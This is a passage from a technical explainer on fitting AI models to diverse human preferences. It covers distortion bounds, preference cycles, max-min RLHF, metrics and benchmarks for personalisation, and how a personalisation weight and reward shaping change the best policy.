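2. For utilities between 0 and 1, straight lines above and below the curve σ give the inequality: (win rate of p over p*) − ½ ≤ β × ( U(p)/4 − ℓ × U(p*) ), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.
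3. By step 1 the left side is at least zero, so U(p*) ÷ U(p) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the unavoidable bound.

The guarantee holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any way of choosing the comparison pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. But a method with the best possible guarantee can still pick the wrong answer. In the opening example with β = 50, A beats B in the pooled vote, so Nash learning also gives everyone A.

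Real losses may be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison, trained on those comparisons, and measured the result with other people's ratings. The simulated choices always favoured the higher-rated coffee, a case in which the theory guarantees nothing. For each of six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise, they compared the result with the best random mix of coffees for that group. Under Nash learning, the best mix for the worst-served group scored on average 1.28 times as high as the trained result.

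Serving the coffees at random, with no training, gave a ratio of 1.12. Training on everyone's comparisons raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several of the groups. Brodkey and colleagues picked some groups because those groups' tastes differed from the average, so these figures don't describe typical groups. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than choosing among everything a language model could write.

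### Preference cycles

Group preferences can also form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even when every person is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can match these majority preferences, because response 1 would have to score higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1.

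Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles or ties. They also show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With only three responses, about 6% of possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle.

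The near-certainty depends on Liu and colleagues' assumptions that each annotator draws a ranking at random and that no response is overwhelmingly likely to be ranked above another. Real users mostly agree that a fluent, correct answer is better than gibberish, so cycles among good answers may be rarer than the theorem implies.

A cycle doesn't always matter. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the fourth could be both the best reward-based choice and the one Nash learning uses. Nash learning mixes several responses only when no response beats every other. Liu and colleagues count this mixing as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences.

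But we can infer little about average satisfaction from a cycle alone. If each user in the three-way split gives their favourite a utility of 1, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0, all three responses average 0.5. A policy that always writes response 1 then does as well on average as one that mixes all three, though mixing changes who gets their favourite and how often.

### Putting the worst-off group first

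Some researchers reject the average as the goal. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argued that a single reward cannot serve distinct groups well. They proved a lower limit on the gap between how well a shared policy serves a group and how well a policy trained for that group alone would serve it. The gap grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. What they call an impossibility result rules out a shared policy that is ideal for every group, but not one with a high average.

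The method first sorts users into groups without using group labels. It assigns each user to the one of several reward models that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It then trains one shared policy, at each step improving it for the group that currently has the lowest reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences hardly conflict, so standard training missed an easy compromise.

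In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 simulate the annotators. They varied the ratio of majority to minority users in the training data and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
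| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin flip. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this, because accuracy weighted by group size is almost the same at 10:1 (68.9%) as at 1:1 (68.6%). *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise traces poor results for minority groups to the averaged training objective, but leaves tests on production data for later work.

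Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged by each group's standards how often each policy's answers beat the original model's. The figures below give the majority's result first, then the minority's.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | One reward, 1:1 data | One reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
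| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The max-min policy seems to help the minority without hurting the majority. But the comparison with the 10:1 policies favours it, because the max-min method appears to have learned from evenly split groups. Its gains over the 1:1 policies are mostly two or three points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the two groups come close to parity under this method only once the minority's share reaches about 20%, and that the minority's scores get worse as its share shrinks. So the method works worst for the smallest groups, which need it most. The paper's remedy is to let the groups' reward models share part of what they learn.

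When groups really do conflict, putting the worst-off first can lower average utility a lot. In the opening example, giving everyone B leaves the majority worst off, with a utility of 0.5. The max-min policy raises the majority's utility by giving A 45% of the time, which puts both groups at about 0.55. The majority gains less than 0.05, the minority loses more than 0.45, and the average falls from 0.70 to 0.55.

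Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off. Adding 0.6 to both of the majority's utilities would change none of their choices, which depend only on the gap between the two. But the minority would then be the worst-off group, and the max-min policy would always give B. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, among rules that combine the groups' utilities for a response into one score, only weighted averages give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to decide how to put the groups' utilities on a common scale.

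### What a little information about annotators can do

The limit comes from not knowing who made which choice, so the obvious remedy is to record it. Halpern and colleagues review several proofs that small additions to the data are enough in principle. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator reveal the full mix of preferences in the population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also work, and how long they take to choose may show how strongly they feel.

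Collecting many comparisons from each user helps only if the training method takes into account which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to standard training and Nash learning in this setting, because neither method does this.

Shirali and colleagues looked for ways to use it in direct alignment, the family of methods that includes DPO. DPO wrongly assumes that the average user's utility gap predicts the average vote. In the opening example with β = 50, the average gap is 0.34 in favour of B, which would imply that almost nobody picks A, but 60% do. If every comparison comes with a second one from the same annotator, a modified version of DPO can correct part of this error.

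If every type of user gives feedback on every pair of responses, direct alignment can find the best shared policy exactly, but only by using just the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of a unanimous vote for one response rather than the other are the product of each type's odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' utility gaps. The developer can therefore calculate the average utility gap from the unanimous votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method that also uses the other votes can guarantee the best shared policy. Using all the data would mean training a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing and storage.

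*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests that reweighting the data could also help. It considers how average utility would change if a developer gave slightly more weight to one source of comparisons. At the end of standard training, these effects average out to zero, but giving some sources more weight and others less may still raise average utility. Average utility can be at its highest only if the effect is zero for every source the developer uses.

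Brodkey and colleagues instead use a conditioned policy, which is given the groups a user belongs to. Their method needs only one comparison per user and matches the unavoidable bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In the coffee study it cut the worst-served group's ratio from 1.28 to 1.08. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.07. The benefit depends on how much group membership reveals about preferences. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, but the bound is the same as for a shared policy if membership is unrelated to preferences.

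## How is personalisation measured?

Brodkey and colleagues could measure satisfaction directly because people had rated all four coffees. Nobody has rated everything a language model might write, so researchers measure personalisation indirectly. They look at how far a user's policy has moved from the shared one, how well a model predicts the user's choices, how good the resulting answers are, or how results vary between users. These measures often give conflicting results, and a system can do well on some of them without helping any user.

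### Distance from the shared policy

Fan and colleagues, whose system trains a policy on each user's device, define the personalisation score of user k as

P_k = average over prompts of KL( π_k ‖ π )

where π_k is the user's individual policy and π is the shared one. Computing it takes only the probabilities that the two policies give to responses, with no feedback from the user. Fan and colleagues use the score in a bound on how far average common reward can fall, but it is a poor guide to whether users benefit.

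For the earlier question about inflation, Ana, Ben and Chloe want the short answer and Dev wants the long one. Suppose the shared policy gives the short answer 75% of the time.

| What the system does | Average personalisation score | How often users get the answer they want |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the shared policy | 0 | 62.5% |
| Gives each user their preferred answer 90% of the time | 0.29 | 90% |
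| Flips a coin to choose an answer for each user, then gives it 90% of the time | 0.51 | 50% |

The coin flip gets the highest score, despite having the worst result, because it makes large changes for users who needed only small ones. Raising Dev's chance of the long answer from 25% to 90% adds 0.95 to the total, while raising Ana's chance of the short answer from 75% to 90% adds only 0.07.

The score also has no upper limit. A policy that always writes one particular string of gibberish scores 13.8 if the shared policy would write that string one time in a million. A low score can be a good result if Ana had little to gain from personalisation.

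In an experiment on film ratings, Fan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation between the model's ranking of items and the user's as a proxy for personalisation. Across ten users, the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 after the last round of training. They interpreted the high values as effective personalisation. But the correlation measures how well the model predicts a user's ranking, and a model that ranked films by general popularity would also get a high correlation for a user with mainstream tastes.

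### Predicting a user's choices

People more often compare two responses than rate a long list, so the usual measure is the accuracy of a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen:

accuracy for user k = share of k's comparisons in which r(chosen) > r(rejected)

*Using Context Is Not Enough*, from September 2026, still uses it to compare personalised reward models. The measured differences can be small. For example, Zhang et al. (2026), in *P-GenRM*, report an average improvement of about 2.3% on the standard benchmarks.

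An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. One baseline is majority-vote accuracy, which is how often the majority's choice matches the user's own. *When Personalization Meets Reality* computes it for three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
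| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |

The user at 33% is a minority user. The simulated users in P-SOUPS disagree so much because its makers gave them opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. Only the TL;DR users, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, are real people, and the majority predicts their choices well. Their agreement with the majority is somewhat inflated, though, because each person's own vote counts towards it. If five people voted at random on every pair, each would still match the majority 69% of the time.

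Methods that model one person at a time can do worse than very simple baselines. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a language model that sees examples of one annotator's past judgements and predicts the next. On items where at least two of three annotators agreed, the model matched the annotator's own label 49% of the time for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. Always guessing that annotator's most common label was right 50% of the time for harmlessness and 46% for helpfulness.

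How much a better method could gain depends on how consistent people are. Room for personalisation is the gap between the two:

room for personalisation = user's consistency with themselves − accuracy of the pooled model

*When Personalization Meets Reality* has no data on whether the TL;DR annotators would repeat their choices, but it suggests that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%. If majority-vote accuracy is used as an estimate of the pooled model's accuracy, personalisation could add at most 3 to 9 points for these annotators. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so it could add up to 67 points for the one at 33% accuracy. A method can therefore make large gains on simulated users that would be impossible with these annotators.

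Asking people the same question twice and measuring how often their answers match underestimates the highest accuracy a model could reach. Someone who picks their favourite 85% of the time will repeat a choice only about 75% of the time, but a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 85% of the time. If a pooled model were 75% accurate for this person, using the repeat rate as the ceiling would show no room for personalisation, even though accuracy could still rise by 10 percentage points.

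### Personalized RewardBench

A reward model can be accurate just by recognising good writing. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to remove this shortcut by building pairs of good answers that differ mainly in how well they suit one user.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts, lifestyle and society. They come from an existing dataset that lists about five points each user wanted the answer to address. For each question, the model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer with instructions to cover these points and another with instructions to avoid them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

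Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the model rewrite any that the annotators found unsatisfactory. The ranges below are averages for the three subject areas.

| | Answers that cover the criteria | Answers that avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| The user's own criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

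The answers differ far more in personal fit than in general quality, where the rejected answers are 0.3 to 0.7 points worse. Ma, Gao and colleagues conclude that the answers differ exclusively in personal fit, which is a little too strong.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It scored 72.4% on arts and 75.5% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74%. All three models now have successors, so these scores are probably out of date.

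Ma, Gao and colleagues present 75.94% as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But in this test the models received no information about the user, so the score shows how often general good judgement happens to match what a particular user wants. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria, it scored 98% to 99%. So the hard part is working out what the user wants, and models can apply the criteria easily once they have them. (Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, which may have helped it.)

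Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. Of the reward models the researchers trained specifically for personalisation, the best scored 70.5% with a user profile.

### From ranking answers to writing them

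Choosing the better of two finished answers is different from writing a good one. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models that choose well also help write good answers.

Training an individual policy for every user is expensive, so they used reward-guided decoding, which steers a shared language model as it writes. At each step the language model proposes several possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The system gives each one a score and writes the highest:

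score = log-probability under the language model + weight × personalised reward

Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as the share of a user's comparisons in which this combined score ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Policy accuracy tests the scoring rule used to generate the text, whereas reward-model accuracy tests only the reward.

On the TL;DR summaries, the two could be far apart. These are the results with the largest of three language models:

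| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE (each user is a mix of shared reward functions) | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU (a small separate network for each user) | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled, no personalisation | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL (infers a hidden user type from past choices) | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| None, language model alone | – | 64.6% |

LoRE made the language model much better at recognising what users had chosen, but the other reward models made it worse. MPU had higher reward accuracy than the pooled model but lower policy accuracy.

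Rezk and colleagues compared the rankings overall using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31 across the three language models, so the two measures put a pair of methods in the same order 54% to 66% of the time. On the PRISM conversations, τ was 0.17 to 0.29.

With only about eight methods in each comparison, τ is very imprecise, and the true relationship could be much stronger or absent. The gap for MPU is more convincing than the correlation. Some of the PRISM figures are also unstable. When the test used one comparison per user, the pooled reward model scored 77.9% and the best personalised model scored 74.3%. With all the test comparisons, the pooled model's lead narrowed to 64.5% against 62.7%.

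Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that somebody else has written. To test text that a model writes itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of academic papers. The system reads an abstract and writes a title, which the researchers compare with the author's real one. In each preference pair, the chosen response is the author's title and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. The benchmark has 485 users for training and 126 new users for testing, with about 49 comparisons per user.

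The main measure was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The columns give the language model's size in billions of parameters.

| | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by the best personalised reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
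| Random examples from the user in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples from the user in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Personalising the reward model gained almost nothing over pooling. On this dataset, LoRE's reward model was right 66% of the time and the pooled one was right 85% of the time, but the titles produced using them scored the same. Neither reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1, and the correlations were slightly negative.

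Putting examples of the user's past choices in the prompt, known as in-context learning, worked better for the two larger models. With the most relevant examples, the largest model scored about 3 points higher than with any reward model. Rezk and colleagues recommend this method for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from personalisation. More than half of it came from random examples, which may mostly have taught the model what academic titles look like. The relevant examples may also have supplied useful technical words, since researchers often write several papers on one topic. Comparing the relevant examples with examples from other authors in the same field would help settle this. The preference pairs have a similar weakness, because a reward model can often reject a title just by detecting that it belongs to a different paper.

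These results also apply only to guided decoding, so accurate reward models might still be useful for training policies. Ma, Gao and colleagues ran a small test of this in *Personalized RewardBench*. They used six reward models to train policies and ranked the policies by how well their answers met users' criteria. The rank correlation with the reward models' benchmark accuracy was 0.37, higher than for two earlier benchmarks. A correlation of that size among six models could easily be chance, although the paper calls the benchmark a faithful predictor. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy. It is safer to test the reward model and the generated text separately, as Seo and Lee (2026) do in *P-Check*.

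### Who judges the answers

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a system's answer to a baseline answer. The result depends heavily on the judge.

The reward model that guided the writing is the least informative judge of it. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare the output it had guided with the language model's unguided output. One of them, GenARM, scored the guided output higher at least 99.8% of the time. But with the largest language model, the titles GenARM guided were slightly less similar to the authors' real titles than the unguided ones were.

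Many studies use a separate language model to judge how well answers are personalised. This can work well when the judge is given each user's criteria. On Personalized RewardBench, such a judge agreed with the human raters on 97.5% of pairs. But general judges can reward answers that only appear personalised. *APM* (2026) reports that answers with phrases imitating personalisation got higher scores even when the system had no information about the user.

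Model judges can also miss answers that use too little personal information. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two human annotators each recognised 34 of 36 such answers, while the best reported model recognised 23. Model judges often labelled these answers too personal instead.

A model judge may agree with human raters and still be wrong about what the user would like. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model judge matched the majority view of human raters 90% of the time. The raters were nine graduate students who read a profile of someone else. Their agreement with the model shows that it can replace outside raters, but not that either accurately predicts the user's preferences.

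Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared personalised answers with generic ones, using facts about users that models had extracted from real conversations. Human annotators, who were not the original users, found the personalised answer better in about 45% of cases and no better in 54.6%. Model judges widely rated it as better, so relying on them alone would have made personalisation look much more successful.

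Results for model judges were even less encouraging in a study with actual users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) concerns a tool that writes personalised research reports. Four model judges saw information about each user, including their papers, and tried to predict which parts of the output that user had liked. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by matching each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style.

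Completing a task can also conflict with suiting the user, so the two need separate scores. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users. Across 19 models, those with higher task scores for travel planning tended to meet fewer of the user's personal needs (rank correlation −0.63). The task score mostly reflected whether the assistant committed to a choice, but one type of user wanted a reason before any choice that couldn't be undone.

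### Comparing answers with what the user wanted

Comparing a model's output with text the user has written measures personalisation without a judge. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, argue that overlap in wording is a good measure because it captures stylistic choices that measures of meaning ignore. They had a model write many answers to each prompt and picked the one closest to the user's real text. The match kept improving as the number of answers grew, but when general reward models picked the answer, adding more answers soon stopped helping.

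They conclude that the model can already write well-personalised answers and that the difficulty is finding them. But choosing the best of many random answers by almost any measure will improve the score on that measure. Their trained selector is stronger evidence, because it had no access to the user's text for the test prompts and still chose closer matches than the general reward models did.

Overlap measures have other limits. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) argues that measures like ROUGE assume one correct answer, when several different answers could suit the same person. People may also want to read something quite unlike what they would write themselves.

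Research on summaries shows why accuracy and personalisation need separate measures. *PerSEval* (Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who want a summary of the same article: Alice, who follows the effects of a war on civilians, and Bob, who follows the battles. A summary that includes everything both readers want scores perfectly on measures that count how much of the wanted text appears. But it isn't personalised, and each reader has to read material they don't want.

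An earlier measure, EGISES, looks at whether the summaries differ between readers as much as they should. For each pair of readers, let X be the difference between the summaries they want and Y the difference between the summaries they get. Leaving out some weights, the formula is

EGISES = 1 − average of min(X, Y) / max(X, Y)

A lower value is better. If the summaries users want differ by 0.8 and the generated ones differ by 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. If Alice and Bob get identical summaries, the ratio is close to 0.

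EGISES improves on the personalisation score because it accounts for how much users' wishes differ. But Dasgupta and colleagues prove that accuracy can change while EGISES stays the same. A system could give Alice a summary about the prime minister and Bob one about protests, and get a good score although neither reader wanted either topic. Their own measure, PerSEval, where higher values are better, multiplies each summary's average ratio by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when summaries are far from what readers wanted.

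In a test with ten summarisation models and headlines that readers had written, PerSEval correlated at 0.73 with human judgement. The researchers chose one of its settings to improve this agreement, so the figure is probably a little high. The five models designed for personalisation all scored below 0.02 on a version of PerSEval based on word overlap, which suggests they barely personalised. Researchers were still using PerSEval in 2025, but it needs several people's preferred summaries of the same text, and few datasets have them.

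### Worst-off users, spread and regret

Because averages can hide badly served users, some studies report the result for the worst-off user or the spread between users. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a reward model that is right half the time for every user has zero spread but benefits nobody. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore report accuracy for majority and minority groups as well as measures of unfairness between users.

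The worst result is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose a model is truly 70% accurate for each of 100 users, and a researcher tests it on 20 comparisons per user. There is about an 80% chance that the model will score 45% or lower for at least one user, who will then look like a minority user. The new users in Rezk and colleagues' PRISM test had fewer than 15 comparisons each on average.

Regret measures how much each user loses compared with the best policy for that user:

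regret for user k = J_k(best policy for k) − J_k(policy that k gets)

Here J_k is the average reward by user k's own standards, minus the KL penalty for straying from the reference model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) includes a short proof that connects regret with distance:

1. Rearranging the formula for user k's best policy π*_k, as in DPO, gives r_k = β × log(π*_k / π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt.
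2. Putting this into J_k cancels π_ref and leaves J_k(π) = constant − β × KL(π ‖ π*_k).
3. The KL term is zero for the best policy, so the regret of any policy π is β × KL(π ‖ π*_k).

Distance is therefore a good measure if it is taken from the user's own best policy instead of the shared one. In the inflation example, suppose β is 1 and each user's best policy gives their preferred answer 90% of the time. The shared policy has a regret of 0.09 for Ana and 1.19 for Dev. If the system gives Ana Dev's policy by mistake, she gets the long answer 90% of the time and her regret rises to 1.76. Her personalisation score, which measures distance from the shared policy, is then 0.95, the same as Dev's when he gets the right policy.

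Personalisation is hard to measure because nobody knows a real user's reward function. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by simulating users. They collected 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's reward function is a different weighted mix of the ten models, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much better one answer is than another for that user. About half the prompts had no answer that a majority of these users liked best.

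Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the simulated users closely resemble people. Neither regret nor satisfaction accounts for harm, so harm from personal context needs separate tests.

| Measure | What it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation score | Response probabilities from the individual and shared policies | Whether the user likes the change |
| Reward-model accuracy | Comparisons by the user that the model hasn't seen | Whether the system writes better answers |
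| Majority-vote accuracy | Several people's votes on the same pairs | How well a personalised model could do |
| Rank correlation | One user's ratings of many items | Whether the user's tastes are unusual |
| Room for personalisation | A pooled model's accuracy and users' repeated choices | Whether any method can achieve the gain |
| Policy accuracy | The user's comparisons and the score that guides writing | The quality of new text |
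| Win rate | A baseline answer and a judge | The user's opinion, unless the user is the judge |
| Similarity to the user's text | Something the user wrote for the same task | The value of a good answer in different words |
| EGISES | Several readers' preferred summaries of one text | Whether each reader got the right content |
| PerSEval | The same summaries, and settings for the accuracy penalty | How much a reader gains from a higher score |
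| Worst-off user | Plenty of data on every user | How everyone else fares |
| Spread across users | Plenty of data on every user | Whether the system serves users equally well or equally badly |
| Regret | Each user's true reward function | How real people fare, if the users are simulated |

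## How does a personalisation weight in the reward change a model?

To calculate regret, Zollo and colleagues had to define a reward function for every simulated user. A developer training a personalised model also needs a reward function for each user, and the simplest choice is a common reward plus weighted feedback from that user.

### The additive reward and its best policy

In this form, which Fan and colleagues use with one weight for all users, the reward for user k is

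R_k(x, y) = R⁰(x, y) + λ × H_k(x, y)

R⁰ is the common reward, H_k is the user feedback term and λ is the personalisation weight. If λ is 0, training uses only the common reward. If λ is 2, one point of user feedback counts as much as two points of common reward.

Training uses the same KL penalty as before, so the best policy has the same exact form, with R_k as the score. Any other policy falls short by its regret, which is β times its KL divergence from the best one. Splitting R_k into its two parts gives

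π*_k is proportional to π_ref × e^( R⁰ / β ) × e^( (λ/β) × H_k )

The user appears only in the last factor, and λ appears there only as the ratio λ/β, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without β. Doubling both λ and β leaves the effect of the feedback unchanged but halves the effect of the common reward.

The first two factors together are the policy that training on the common reward alone would produce. The individual policy is therefore also the best policy for the user's feedback alone, given a penalty with coefficient β/λ for straying from that common policy. A larger λ lets the user's policy move further from the common one.

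### Two users and two responses

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and β is 1. The common reward is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. User 1 prefers A by 1 point and user 2 prefers B by 1 point.

The total reward gap in favour of B is then 0.5 − λ for user 1 and 0.5 + λ for user 2. If there are only two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the best policy chooses B with probability σ(gap/β).

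| λ | Probability of B for user 1 | Probability of B for user 2 | Average common reward | Chance that a user gets the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.311 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.299 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.277 | 0.87 |

For λ = 1, user 1 gets B with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378 and user 2 gets B with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818. Only B earns any common reward, so the average common reward is 0.5 × (0.378 + 0.818)/2 = 0.299. User 1 gets A with probability 0.622, and averaging this with user 2's 0.818 for B gives 0.72.

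The average common reward falls slowly because user 2's gain partly offsets user 1's loss. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the common reward drops from 0.311 to 0.091 for user 1 but rises from 0.311 to 0.462 for user 2, whose taste agrees with it. The trade-off also worsens as λ grows. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average common reward by 0.012 and raises satisfaction by 22 percentage points, while raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the reward by 0.022 and raises satisfaction by 15 points. However large λ becomes, the average common reward in this example can't fall below 0.25, the level at which each user always gets their favourite.

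User 1 starts to get A more often than B when λ passes 0.5, because the weighted preference then outweighs the gap in common reward. With a large enough λ, the same would happen even if A were much worse. If A contained a serious error and B were better by 5 points, user 1 would get A 0.7% of the time at λ = 0 and 4.7% of the time at λ = 2. An additive reward makes bad responses less likely but doesn't rule them out. A developer who wants to exclude A altogether has to do it separately, for example with a filter.

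### Averaging the feedback into one shared policy

Suppose the developer gives both users one shared policy and trains it on the average of their rewards. The average feedback is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for A and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for B. These terms cancel, so the gap in total reward between A and B is 0.5 whatever λ is. Both users get B 62% of the time, the average common reward stays at 0.311, and the average chance that a user gets their preferred response stays at 50%.

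The weight λ personalises a model only if the policy can differ between users. Otherwise, a developer could collect feedback from every user, give it a large weight, and still have a model that treats them all alike.

When the groups are unequal, the feedback no longer cancels, and raising λ moves the model's answers for everyone towards the majority's preference. With three users like user 1 and one like user 2, the average feedback favours A by 0.5, and the total gap in favour of B is 0.5 − 0.5λ. The probability of B falls from 62% at λ = 0 to 50% at λ = 1 and 38% at λ = 2. Average satisfaction rises from 44% to 56%, but the one user who wants B gets it less often as λ increases. OpenAI's April 2025 update used feedback of this kind, a thumbs-up signal pooled across users.

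### When the reference model leans against the user

The example's even reference may favour user 1 more than a real model would. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. If β is 1 and the developer trains on exactly those values, the user gets the neutral response only 23% of the time. If the developer exaggerates the values to 3 and 0, the figure rises to 69%.

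In the additive form, with no common reward, this is the same as raising λ from 1 to 3. The user would need a λ of about 2.2, the logarithm of 9, just to get the neutral response half the time. Two users with equally strong preferences can need quite different weights if one of them wants something the reference model rarely writes.

Exaggeration also weakens the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward model, so Wang, Lin and colleagues cap the reward at B and ask which reward within the cap would serve the user best. They prove that the best reward gives B to every response the user values above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average value to the user of the resulting policy's responses. In the political example with a cap of 3, that average is 1.69, which lies between the user's values for the two responses, so the exaggerated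 scores of 3 and 0 are already the best choice.

In tests on reward-guided decoding, GPT-4 judged the method's answers at least as good as each alternative's in more than 66% of comparisons on average. That figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than a 66% win rate would be.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a term to the reward doesn't always change which policy is best. If a user gives every response a thumbs-up, H_k adds the same amount to all of them, and the best policy is the same for every λ. User 1's feedback affects the policy because it gives A and B different scores for the same prompt.

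Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied agents that take a series of steps, such as a robot walking or, in the present case, a model holding a conversation. Give each state s of the conversation a number Φ(s), which they call its potential, and add this bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

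Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so a conversation that passes through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 earns a total bonus of (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀. If every conversation ends at the same potential, this total depends only on where the conversation began. The bonuses then can't make one policy better than another, but they can speed up learning by rewarding progress early.

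They also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy unless the developer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known bugs to such bonuses. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for stepping away, can keep earning bonuses by going round in circles.

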